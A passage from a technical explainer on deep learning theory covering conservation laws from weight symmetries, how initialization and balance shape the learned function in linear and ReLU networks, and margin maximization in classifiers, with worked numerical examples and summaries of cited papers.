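| Component | Continuous symmetries | Conserved quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, with rotary encoding | 8 | 4 |
| Values and outputs | 32 | 20 |
| SwiGLU neurons | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 56 | 40 |

The block has 640 weights, so the laws still leave 600 directions open.

Many large models replace the single gated layer with a mixture of experts, which is a set of such layers and a small gating matrix that sets how much each one contributes to a given input. Tran and colleagues show that every expert keeps its own SwiGLU laws. If the gate is a softmax, the translation symmetry adds one more conserved vector, the sum of the gating matrix's rows. The same laws hold when only the k highest-scoring experts are active, for k greater than 1. With a single active expert, the normalized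 gate always equals 1, so gradient flow does not change the gating weights.

Fine-tuning often uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a product AB that it adds to them. Nguyen and Montúfar note that this conserves AᵀA − BBᵀ, whatever the architecture of the rest of the network. In general, a component's conservation laws carry over to the whole network under the same condition as its symmetries. But completeness carries over only if the function of the whole network determines the function of each part, which nobody has proved for a full transformer. Tran and colleagues' method fails for layer normalization and for stacked layers, where the functions involved cannot be extended to the whole complex plane.

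### Laws that come from the data

All these laws hold for every dataset. Real data often have symmetries too, such as when mirroring an image leaves its meaning unchanged, and developers sometimes add symmetry by including transformed copies of each example. In *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) investigated whether data symmetry creates additional laws and found that the answer depends mainly on the loss.

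Their smallest example is the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Each training input appears together with its two cyclic shifts, all with the same label. Split the weights into their average and the vector p of deviations from it. Once one averages the squared error over the three shifts, it depends on p only through the length of p. Gradient flow therefore shrinks p without turning it, and the ratio

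(w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃)

stays constant. For the weights (5, 1, 0), the average is 2, the deviations are (3, −1, −2) and the ratio is 2/3. Halving all the deviations leaves it at 2/3. This is the angle law from the earlier two-weight example. The data have only a threefold symmetry, but the squared error contains no powers of the weights above the second, and at that level a threefold symmetry is indistinguishable from a full rotation.

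The researchers trained this model on four random points, with and without the shifted copies. With the copies, the ratio stayed almost constant to numerical precision over 150 steps. Without them, it changed by several orders of magnitude more. Each finite step multiplies p by a single number, so the law does not depend on infinitely small steps. But the law is of little use for prediction, because unless all the inputs have three equal coordinates, p shrinks towards zero and the final function no longer depends on p's direction.

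Galley and colleagues extend the construction to models in which the input and weights separate as f(x) = M(θ)T(x), where T does not depend on the weights. These include polynomial networks and an attention variant without softmax. Many classification losses, such as the logistic loss, are smooth, non-polynomial functions of the product of output and label. With these losses, a finite symmetry of the data adds no conservation laws for almost all starting weights, because the loss contains infinitely many powers, which together distinguish a finite symmetry from an infinite one. Neither theorem covers the loss used to train language models, which is cross-entropy over many possible next words.

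### Checking a claimed law

The quickest way to check a claimed conserved quantity, without any training, is to take the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the loss, using random weights and a random example. The result must be zero, up to rounding error, for every example.

We can do this check by hand for a ReLU neuron with incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 3. On the input (2, 1), its weighted sum is 4 and its output is 12. If the correct output is 10 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss gradient is (12, 6) for the incoming weights and 8 for the outgoing one. The balance ‖w‖² − u² has gradient (2, 4, −6), and its dot product with the loss gradient is 24 + 24 − 48 = 0. For the sum ‖w‖² + u², which is not conserved, the dot product is 96.

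A short training run provides a second check. For the network uvx with correct output 1 at x = 1, each step of gradient descent multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²(uv − 1)². Starting from (2, 1) with η = 0.1, one step leads to (1.9, 0.8). The conserved quantity u² − v² falls 1%, from 3 to 2.97, while u² + v² falls 15%, from 5 to 4.25. With η = 0.01, the conserved quantity falls only to 2.9997. Making η ten times smaller makes the error per step a hundred times smaller, but the same stretch of training takes ten times as many steps, so the total error falls about tenfold. If the drift in a supposedly conserved quantity does not shrink in this way, the conservation law is probably wrong.

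Tracking a similar quantity that is not conserved is important for comparison, because any function of the weights looks constant while the weights barely move. In a small language model, Nguyen and Montúfar compared the difference W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K with the corresponding sum. The difference usually drifted less, though some of the conservation laws for the value and output weights held less well later in the run.

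The check without training reveals an error in the literature on mixtures of experts. Tran and colleagues state that the sum of the gating rows is also conserved when the gate uses normalized sigmoids instead of a softmax. Suppose two experts have gating scores of 0 and ln 3. Their sigmoids are 0.5 and 0.75, so the first expert's share is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Adding ln 3 to both scores raises the sigmoids to 0.75 and 0.9 and the share to about 0.45, so the translation is not a symmetry. Whenever the experts' outputs differ, some labels produce a gradient that changes the sum of the gating rows. When the scores are nearly equal, as they are at the start of training from small gating weights, a common shift has almost no effect on the shares, so the error could easily go unnoticed in a training run.

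Random examples should also vary widely. A GELU neuron tested only on large inputs would look almost like a ReLU neuron, and a law that depends on symmetric data would appear to hold until it was tested on an example without its transformed copies.

To look for missing laws, one can collect the loss gradients of many random examples and compute how many independent directions they span. The number of weights minus this rank is an upper limit on the number of independent laws at typical weights. If the known independent laws reach this limit, as they do for the ReLU layer, the list is complete. The 2×2 linear network has a limit of four but only three known laws, and only the Lie brackets can show that there is no fourth. The count also depends on the weights at which it is made. If a ReLU neuron is dead on every possible input, gradient flow cannot move its weights, so each is conserved separately,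 and a count made there would be too high for the rest of weight space.

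## Predicting the learned function from the starting weights

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq objects that the conserved quantities of neural networks seem "mostly boring". In physics, systems with different conserved values often behave very differently, such as a ball of gas with high energy and angular momentum and one with little of either. But in a neural network, a conserved quantity mostly gives the position along a direction in which the loss is flat, and weight settings connected by a symmetry behave alike.

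The network uvx fits this description, because all its possible endpoints compute the same function. However, the objection is based on comparing networks at a single moment. The conserved value also affects how fast a network responds to training, and in some networks that speed determines which function is learned.

### Starting points that lead to different functions

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse a very simple network in which this happens. It is a linear model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares:

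f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, where βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

Theorists call this a diagonal linear network because each input has its own weights. If all the weights start at the same positive value α, every βᵢ starts at 0 and the network outputs 0 on every input, whatever α is.

Write gᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ. By the chain rule, gradient flow moves the weights as follows:

duᵢ/dt = −2uᵢgᵢ

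dvᵢ/dt = 2vᵢgᵢ

The product uᵢvᵢ therefore changes at the rate −2uᵢvᵢgᵢ + 2uᵢvᵢgᵢ = 0 and keeps its starting value α². The symmetry behind this law is

(u, v) → (u cosh s + v sinh s, u sinh s + v cosh s)

which leaves u² − v² unchanged. Applied to (α, α), it multiplies both weights by eˢ. All the starting points under consideration thus lie on a single orbit, and if symmetric weights always behaved alike, the choice of α would not matter.

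To find the endpoint, let Gᵢ be the total of gᵢ accumulated over training. The two equations have the solutions uᵢ = αe^(−2Gᵢ) and vᵢ = αe^(2Gᵢ), so

βᵢ = α²(e^(−4Gᵢ) − e^(4Gᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(−4Gᵢ)

For squared error, the slopes are g = Xᵀr, where the rows of X are the training inputs and r lists the current errors. The errors change during training but X does not, so −4G = Xᵀν for some vector ν with one entry per training example. This gives

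arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = (Xᵀν)ᵢ

Together with the requirement that the network fit the data, this equation determines both ν and β, and nobody has to simulate the training.

For a single training example with input (1, 2) and correct output 2, ν is one number, β₁ = 2α² sinh ν, and β₂ = 2α² sinh 2ν. A perfect fit requires β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. Solving this equation for ν at three values of α gives the following results.

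| Starting value α | Learned (β₁, β₂) | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 0.001 | (0.001, 1.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three networks fit the example exactly, but on the new input (1, 0) they output 0.40, 0.10 and 0.001. Applying a symmetry to the starting weights changed the function the network learned.

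The reason is speed. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4(uv)², and uv stays at α², each coefficient obeys

dβᵢ/dt = −4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)gᵢ = −4√(βᵢ² + 4α⁴) · gᵢ

The conservation law eliminates u and v, leaving an equation for the function alone. If α is large, the square root is nearly constant, so the coefficients move in proportion to their slopes, here in the ratio 1 to 2, as they would in ordinary linear regression. If α is small, the square root is close to |βᵢ| for most of training, so each coefficient grows in proportion to its own size and any lead widens. When β₂ reaches 1, β₁ has only reached about α.

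Determining the network's four weights takes four equations, but the two conserved products and the perfect fit give only three. The fourth comes from ν, because both coefficients depend on the same accumulated error.

### From the shortest solution to the sparsest

Woodworth and colleagues also identify what this network minimizes. Among all interpolating solutions, gradient flow reaches the one with the smallest value of

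Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

The derivative of q is arcsinh(z/2), so the equation for βᵢ above is the condition for a minimum of Q among the solutions that fit the data. Near zero, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α leads to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) behaves like |z| log|z|, and as α shrinks towards zero the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Minimizing that sum favours sparse solutions, in which many coefficients are zero. In the example, the solution is close to (0.4, 0.8) when α is large and close to (0, 1) when α is near zero.

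The change from one extreme to the other is also a change from lazy to rich training. In the lazy regime, the network's internal features barely change, while in the rich regime they change substantially. Researchers usually measure this with the tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. It gives the effect of a small training step on x′ on the output at x. In the diagonal network, input i contributes to the kernel with the factor 4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²). With α = 10, training changes the factor for the second input by less than 0.001%. With α = 0.001, it grows about 500,000-fold.

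Which regime generalizes better depends on the task. Suppose the correct answer uses only r of d inputs. Among solutions that fit the training data perfectly, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values needs on the order of r log d examples to generalize well, whereas the one with the smallest Euclidean norm needs on the order of d.

The sparse limit can be very hard to reach. With the training input (1, 1.1) and correct output 1.1, the sparsest solution by this measure is again (0, 1), but α = 0.001 gives about (0.23, 0.79). The two coefficients grow at such similar rates that reducing β₁ to 0.01 requires an α of about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues prove that α must in general be exponentially small in the desired accuracy. A very small α also slows training, because the weights start near zero, where the gradient vanishes. In deeper models, where the coefficients are differences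 of third or higher powers, the limit is the same but α doesn't need to be nearly as small.

The weights need not all start at the same value. If both weights of the first input start at 20 and both weights of the second at 10, training on the example with input (1, 2) gives the coefficients (1.0, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 0.8). Each conserved product determines how strongly training implicitly penalizes one coefficient. As the overall scale of the starting weights shrinks, the effect of these differences disappears, and in the sparse limit it matters only that all the products are close to zero.

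In ordinary linear regression, gradient flow converges to the interpolating weights nearest to its starting point. In the diagonal network, this rule gives the right answer in the limits of very large and very small α but not in between.

### Singular values that grow one after another

The coefficients of a diagonal network interact only through the errors. Matrix factorization is a step closer to ordinary networks. The model is a matrix W = UVᵀ, which is also a two-layer linear network, and a typical task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix from a few known ones. The known entries do not determine the missing ones, but in practice gradient descent from small weights tends to fill them in so that W has low rank, meaning few nonzero singular values.

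Balance helps to explain why. Gradient flow conserves UᵀU − VᵀV, and if both factors start close to zero, this difference starts close to zero and stays there. Consider one singular value σ = ab, where a and b are the contributions of the two factors and a² − b² = h. As in the network uvx, σ changes at a speed proportional to

a² + b² = √(h² + 4σ²)

When h = 0, the speed is proportional to σ, so small singular values grow exponentially and those with the strongest support in the data become much larger than the rest. The speed is nearly constant when h is large, so all the singular values grow together. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) finds the same in diagonal networks, where the starting value of u² + v² controls the transition between regimes. This sum is large if either weight is large, so imbalance alone can make training lazy.

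Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, work through a case that one can solve exactly. The model is W = UUᵀ, every entry of the target is known, and W starts at α times the identity matrix. If the target has singular values μᵢ, those of W follow

σᵢ(t) = αμᵢ / (α + (μᵢ − α)e^(−2μᵢt))

Suppose the target has singular values 4 and 1, and α is one millionth. W's larger singular value reaches half its final value at about t = 1.9, and the smaller one does so at about t = 6.9. At t = 3 they are 3.999 and 0.0004, so W is almost exactly rank one. With α = 0.1 the stages overlap, and the smaller value is already 0.41 when the larger reaches 3.9.

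When some entries are missing, there is no such formula, but the same process occurs. Li, Luo and Lyu prove that gradient flow from an infinitesimally small start follows the same path as an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning, under technical conditions such as a unique fastest direction of descent at each stage. The algorithm first finds a stationary point of the loss among rank-one matrices. If that point is not a global minimum, it adds the direction in which the loss falls fastest and continues with rank two, and so on. If the path leads to a rank-one matrix that fits the data, training ends there.

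More layers strengthen the bias toward low-rank solutions. In a product of L matrices that start balanced, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/L), which is σ for two layers and σ^(4/3) for three. With more layers, small singular values therefore lag further behind large ones, and the bias appears with starting weights that are not as small. Balance is an idealization, but apparently a good one. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) reports an excellent match between balanced gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent with small steps and near-zero starting weights. The result depends on the optimizer, and *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) finds that Adam loses the low-rank bias.

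### A conjecture that failed

Researchers first tried to describe this bias, like the one in diagonal networks, as the minimization of a norm. The natural candidate was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that gradient flow started close to zero reaches the interpolating solution with the smallest nuclear norm. In one of their experiments, gradient descent recovered a 50×50 matrix of rank two from 300 measurements, although the model did not limit the rank.

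They proved the conjecture for measurements whose matrices commute, meaning the order of multiplication makes no difference. In that case the problem reduces to separate coefficients, as in the diagonal network. The proof fails when the matrices do not commute, because alternating between measurements can then move W in directions that no single measurement would. This is the same parallel-parking effect that limits the number of conservation laws.

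Experiments on matrix completion raised doubts about whether gradient descent minimizes the nuclear norm. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) found that when many entries were known, gradient descent matched the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which in that case is also the solution with the smallest rank. With fewer known entries, the results suggested that gradient descent tends towards low rank even when this means a higher nuclear norm. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* then presented simple completion problems in which the rank falls towards its minimum during training while every norm grows towards infinity.

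A counterexample by Li, Luo and Lyu disproved the conjecture that gradient flow from an infinitesimal start finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The only known entries in their symmetric 4×4 matrix are a 1 in row 1, column 3, a 100 in both row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3, and the mirror images of these three. The smallest possible nuclear norm is 400, which a rank-two matrix achieves, but gradient flow reaches a rank-one matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002. The missing entry in row 2, column 4 would be 1 under the conjecture, whereas gradient flow fills in 10,000.

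The conjecture had a proof in a special case and experimental support, and it gives the right answer in many ordinary problems. But it described a side effect of the training dynamics rather than the rule that determines the learned solution, which is a useful warning for anyone who wants to predict trained networks.

### Starting with unequal layers

In the factorization results, balance was an assumption. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, made it the variable, starting from a linear network with a single hidden neuron:

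f(x) = a(w · x)

The function of a two-layer linear network with one hidden neuron, input weights w and output weight a depends only on β = aw. If the two layers have learning rates η_w and η_a, training conserves δ = η_w a² − η_a‖w‖², which is the ordinary balance a² − ‖w‖² when both rates are 1. A start is called upstream if δ is positive, because the earlier layer then learns faster, and downstream if δ is negative.

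As in the diagonal network, the law turns the equations for the weights into one for the function:

dβ/dt = −M∇L(β), where M = ½(κ + δ)I + ½(κ − δ)ββᵀ/‖β‖²

Here κ = √(δ² + 4η_aη_w‖β‖²), and ∇L(β) is the gradient of the loss with respect to β. When δ is large and positive, M is close to δ times the identity, and β follows the path of ordinary linear regression. When δ is large and negative, only the last term of M matters, so β grows or shrinks along its current direction and turns very slowly.

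Upstream and downstream starts can lead to different functions on the same data. Suppose the training example is again input (1, 2) with output 2, and β starts near zero, pointing along (1, 0). In a strongly upstream network, β ends near (0.4, 0.8), the shortest solution. In a strongly downstream network, it ends near (2, 0), because the network can fit the example without changing β's direction. On the new input (0, 1), the first network outputs about 0.8 and the second about 0. Kunin and colleagues prove a general formula in which δ sets the trade-off between keeping β short and preserving its initial direction.

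ReLU networks behave differently, because the direction of a neuron's incoming weights determines which inputs activate it. When β turns, the features change. With both learning rates equal to 1, the direction of a neuron turns at a rate proportional to

(√(δ² + 4‖β‖²) + δ) / (2‖β‖)

For a small neuron with ‖β‖ = 0.01, this factor is about 100 if δ = 1, exactly 1 if δ = 0, and about 0.01 if δ = −1. An upstream start therefore makes a linear network lazy, but it makes a ReLU network with small initial outputs learn features faster than any other start does.

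| Start | Linear network with one neuron | Two-layer ReLU network, small initial outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (δ ≫ 0) | Lazy | Rich, with very fast changes of direction |
| Balanced (δ = 0) | Rich | Rich |
| Downstream (δ ≪ 0) | Lazy at first, rich after a delay | Lazy, or rich after a delay if there are too few neurons |

The researchers tested this by training ReLU networks with 50 hidden neurons to imitate a fixed network with three. They used 1,000 training examples with 100 inputs each and averaged the results over 16 random seeds. Every network output 0 for every input at the start. For a given seed and overall scale, the starting networks differed only by the rescaling symmetry of their neurons, so they were all on the same orbit. Their errors on 10,000 new inputs still differed, and small upstream starts gave the lowest errors. (One figure caption in the paper calls these starts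 lazy, but the text makes clear that they are rich.) Differences in balance alone therefore changed what the networks learned, which is direct evidence against the objection in a nonlinear network.

Experiments with larger architectures give similar but less direct evidence. Kunin and colleagues varied the size of the first layer's starting weights and, in networks without normalization layers, rescaled the last layer to keep the initial function the same. In a network with three hidden layers, this changed how many examples the network needed to learn an artificial hierarchical task. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, starting with smaller embedding weights, which make up less than 6% of the model's weights, shortened the time to grokking, the sudden rise in accuracy on new inputs long after the model has fitted the training data. In an image classifier trained on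 CIFAR-10, the same kind of change altered the smoothness of the first layer's filters but left training and test accuracy about the same, so accuracy may not reveal even large internal differences between networks.

### Nonlinear networks in more recent work

In nonlinear networks, most exact predictions are of the weights. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) study a network that learns to imitate another from random inputs, using each example only once. The neurons in both networks square their weighted sums. When the learner has six neurons and its target has three, the weight settings with zero error form a 12-dimensional family. The researchers prove that training with small steps reaches the member of this family nearest to the starting weights, and they trace this to a matrix that stays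 constant during training.

This is a precise prediction for a nonlinear network, but it supports Bushnaq. The learner is effectively trained on unlimited data, so every zero-error setting of its weights computes the target's function, and the constant matrix only determines which of these equivalent settings it reaches. The matrix is also not strictly a conserved quantity, because its formula contains the target's weights and so depends on the task.

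Other researchers use the laws as tools. Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, derive the balance laws of ReLU and linear layers from a single identity. They note that many analyses of two-layer ReLU networks use the balance to express the size of each outgoing weight through the norm of the incoming ones, which removes one unknown per neuron. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, reverse the usual question and ask how to write a model so that training favours a chosen solution. They replace each coefficient of a linear model with

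½v(3u² − v² + 3)

for which gradient flow conserves u(u² − 3v² + 3). Noisy training with finite steps does not conserve this quantity exactly, and under suitable conditions it drives it to zero and the coefficient towards 1 or −1. On a physics problem whose true coefficients are all 1 or −1, the method performed as well as a model with an explicit penalty. The model is still linear in its inputs, however, so the nonlinearity is only in how the weights produce the coefficients.

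### Where the objection still holds

The exact formulas for the diagonal network and the single linear neuron assume gradient flow, known starting weights, no weight decay, and training that ends at a perfect fit. Training can end this way with squared error, but the usual classification losses keep falling as the weights grow, so predictions for classifiers use margins instead. The low-rank results also need starting weights very close to zero. Standard random starting weights do not meet this condition. Kunin and colleagues note that under two common schemes, the balances of individual neurons average zero but vary substantially, even in very wide networks.

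A wide network can be lazy even when its initial outputs are tiny. If the factors U and V have k columns of random entries, each entry of UVᵀ is a sum of k terms that partly cancel. The diagonal entries of UUᵀ and VVᵀ are sums of squares, which do not cancel, so they are larger by a factor of about √k. Woodworth and colleagues show that this larger scale determines whether the network is lazy. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard initializations were right at the edge of the lazy regime, where neither of the two simple limits is reliable.

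The most restrictive assumption is that the model is linear in its inputs. The derivations work because the conservation law leaves an equation that involves only the function. In a ReLU network, each neuron responds only to the examples that activate it, and this set changes as the neuron's weights change direction. Kunin and colleagues therefore predict how the features of ReLU networks evolve but not which interpolating solution the networks reach, and they cite earlier findings that extending the endpoint formulas to such networks is very difficult or impossible. The laws also become scarcer relative to the number of weights, from one law for every two weights in a diagonal network to 40 laws for 640 weights in the small transformer block described earlier.

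Bushnaq's objection is right about trained networks, where moving along an orbit changes nothing a user could observe. It would be wrong if extended to starting points, because balance at the start can change the learned function. The size of this change can be computed in linear models and has been measured in small ReLU networks. The objection still stands in practice for language models, because nobody has a formula that predicts their behaviour on a new input from their conserved quantities.

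## Predicting the solution reached late in training from margins

The formulas in the previous section need an endpoint at which the network fits the data exactly, but classifiers usually train on a loss that never reaches zero. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and the sign of the output f(x) is the prediction. The product q = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss is

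log(1 + e^(−q))

This is positive for every finite q. A classifier that gets every training example right can still lower its loss by making all its outputs larger, so the weights keep growing. Cross-entropy, the version for more than two classes, behaves the same way. The weights have no endpoint to solve for, and Zhao notes that the meaningful thing to predict is the direction in which they grow.

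### The direction a linear classifier takes

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found this direction for linear classifiers f(x) = w·x. The margin of w is the smallest q among the training examples divided by the length of w, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest example. If some w classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the direction with the largest margin, whatever the starting weights. After t steps the weights are

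w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives q ≥ 1 on every example, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets.

This happens because a well-classified example pulls on the weights with strength close to e^(−q). If one example has q = 10 and another has q = 20, the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. As the weights grow, only the examples closest to the boundary still matter, and the weights become a combination of those examples. The starting weights stop mattering because they are finite, while the sum of the updates grows without limit. This depends on the exponential tail of the loss, and losses that fall off like a power of q lead to other directions.

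A case with two examples has an exact solution. Let the input (2, 0) have label 1 and the input (0, −1) have label −1, so that the two values of q are 2w₁ and w₂. With the exponential loss e^(−q), which is almost equal to the logistic loss when q is large, gradient flow gives

dw₁/dt = 2e^(−2w₁), dw₂/dt = e^(−w₂)

The solution starting from (0, 0) is w₁ = ½ ln(1 + 4t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t). The shortest vector with 2w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1 is (½, 1), so the ratio w₂/w₁ should approach 2.

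| Time t | Training loss | w₂/w₁ | Output on the new input (7, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 1.67 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 1.82 | −2.1 |
| 10¹² | about 10⁻¹² | 1.90 | −9.0 |

The predicted class of the new input changes at about t = 16,000, when the training loss is already below 0.0001. A different start has only a temporary effect. From (3, 0), the ratio is 0.79 at t = 10 but 1.82 by t = 1,000,000, as before. A third training example at (3, 3) with label 1 would not change the limit, because (½, 1) gives it q = 4.5, well beyond the margin.

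The table also shows how slow the convergence is. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the training time. Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, although their theorem does not cover such networks. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. Larger weights increase the probability a network assigns to its remaining wrong answers, which raises the loss. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate classifier.

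For linear models, this theory can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In Levine's one-dimensional coin game, whether a linear policy learns "move right" or "go to the coin" depends on how the inputs encode the game, not on the starting weights. Suppose one input, of size a, gives the coin's side, and another, of size b, gives the side where the level ends. In training, the coin and the level's end are both on the right, so the input is (a, b) and the weights grow along (a, b). If the coin moves to the left, the input becomes (−a, b) and the output is proportional to b² − a², so the agent ignores the coin whenever b is larger than a.

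### Scaling all the weights of a deep network

The extension to deep networks starts from another property that one can read off the architecture. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^L:

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x)

A ReLU network with L layers and no biases has this property, and the small network uvx is homogeneous of degree 2. Multiplying all the weights by a constant is not a parameter symmetry, because the outputs change, although the predicted classes do not. Yang and Ziyin treat it as an equivariance, meaning a change of the weights that transforms the outputs in a known way, and derive its consequences by the same method as for symmetries. Differentiating the equation above at c = 1 gives θ · ∇f = L·f, where a symmetry would give zero. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, it follows that

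d(½‖θ‖²)/dt = L · Σₙ qₙe^(−qₙ)

Once the network classifies every example correctly, each term on the right is positive, so the norm of the weights must grow. A scale symmetry, such as the one before a normalization layer, would instead keep that norm constant.

This growth weakens the influence of the conserved balances. A balance of 3 is a large difference when the squared sizes on the two sides of a neuron are 4 and 1, but it hardly matters when they are 1,003 and 1,000. The balances can therefore shape early training and still have almost no effect on the final proportions of the weights.

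To compare directions fairly, one has to remove the effect of size. The normalized margin of a homogeneous network is

γ(θ) = minₙ qₙ / ‖θ‖^L

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that a smoothed version of it, log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L, never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is correct. The smoothed and exact versions converge as the weights grow. The proof splits the movement of the weights into growth and turning, and shows that the smoothed margin rises whenever the weights turn. Since the margin has an upper limit, the turning must eventually become slow compared with the growth. Any direction that the weights approach in the limit is then a stationary point of the problem

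minimize ½‖θ‖², subject to qₙ ≥ 1 for every example n

At a stationary point, θ is a combination of the gradients ∇qₙ with nonnegative coefficients, and only examples with qₙ = 1 contribute. This is the deep-network counterpart of the linear result, but it is weaker because a deep network can have many stationary points with different margins, while a linear classifier has only the maximum margin solution.

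The theorem covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, since it requires a smooth activation for gradient descent with finite steps. It does not cover networks with biases, although the margin also grew in Lyu and Li's experiments with them. Current language models fall outside it because softmax attention and SwiGLU layers are not homogeneous, and because no model can predict every next word correctly when the same text sometimes continues in different ways.

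Deep networks also approach the limit slowly. The norm of the weights grows only like (log t)^(1/L). When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and still rising. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes.

### Why starting weights can still matter

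A network with two ReLU neurons, f(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + u₂σ(w₂·x), shows what the weaker guarantee allows. Let the training examples be (5, −1) and (−1, 5), both with label 1, and let the outgoing weights start positive.

If both neurons start out pointing along (1, 1) with the same sizes, each responds equally to both examples, so the examples' effects on its direction cancel. The neurons keep their direction, and the normalized margin approaches 1.41. If one neuron instead starts along (5, −1) and the other along (−1, 5), the dot product of these vectors is −10, so each neuron is inactive on the other's example and is trained only on its own. The neurons never turn, and the margin approaches 1.27. Small changes to this second start don't change that limit, because each neuron is still inactive on the other's example.

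Both networks classify the training data perfectly, and both directions are stationary points, so more training would not make the directions converge. If we scale the networks so that they output 1 on the training examples, the first outputs 0 on the new input (−2, 1) and the second outputs about 0.27.

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that, for some networks, a stationary point is at least a local optimum, because the problem near it reduces to a convex one. This stronger guarantee would not help here, since the second network is already at a local optimum. Predicting the learned function therefore requires knowing which stationary point the starting weights lead to, or finding a task where training reaches the largest margin in practice.

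### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face with p hours. With p = 71, 60 + 20 gives 9. Researchers who examined the internals of trained networks found that the networks solve this task by representing numbers as rotations around a circle, with cosine waves in their weights. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived these waves from the margin.

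Their network has one hidden layer and no biases. Each neuron looks up a number u_a for the first input and v_b for the second, squares their sum, and uses the result to scale a vector w of p output scores:

(u_a + v_b)² w

The network's answer is the output with the highest score, and q is the correct output's score minus the highest wrong one. The network is homogeneous of degree 3. The researchers measure its size by the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed norms instead of the ordinary Euclidean norm. A neuron's contributions to this sum and to the output then grow at the same rate, so the proof can spread weight over many neurons without reducing the margin.

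For a prime p greater than 2, at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and a training set of all p² pairs, the largest possible normalized margin is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

Every network that reaches it consists of neurons whose weights are cosine waves of a single frequency k:

u_a = λ cos(2πka/p + φ_u), v_b = λ cos(2πkb/p + φ_v), w_c = λ cos(2πkc/p + φ_w)

with φ_u + φ_v = φ_w. All (p − 1)/2 frequencies occur somewhere in the network.

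A neuron uses only one frequency because splitting its weight between frequencies would reduce its contribution to the margin. Averaged over all pairs of inputs, this contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is a product of three amplitudes, one each from u, v and w. The norm limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. If a neuron splits its weight evenly between two frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the total is 71% of what one frequency would give.

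Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 500 neurons on the case p = 71 for 40,000 steps of gradient descent, with a small penalty on the same cubic norm. The formula gives a maximum margin of about 0.00046, and the trained network's margin approached this value. Almost all the power in each neuron's input weights was at a single frequency, and all 35 frequencies appeared across the network. In a ReLU network trained with the usual penalty on squared weights, about 90% of each neuron's power was at one frequency.

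This is one of the most detailed matches between a derived solution and a trained nonlinear network. However, the theorem describes the global minimum of a loss with an explicit, vanishingly small penalty and does not prove that gradient descent reaches it. The training set also contains every possible input, so the prediction concerns how the network computes its answers and cannot be tested on new inputs.

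The experiment also provides little evidence about which alternative solutions training avoids. Morwani and colleagues describe one such alternative, a network that memorizes the addition table using two neurons for every pair of inputs. Even with the best scaling of its weights, its margin for p = 71 is only about a sixth of the maximum. But it needs 10,082 neurons, and the trained network had 500, too few to implement it.

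### Which representations a network learns

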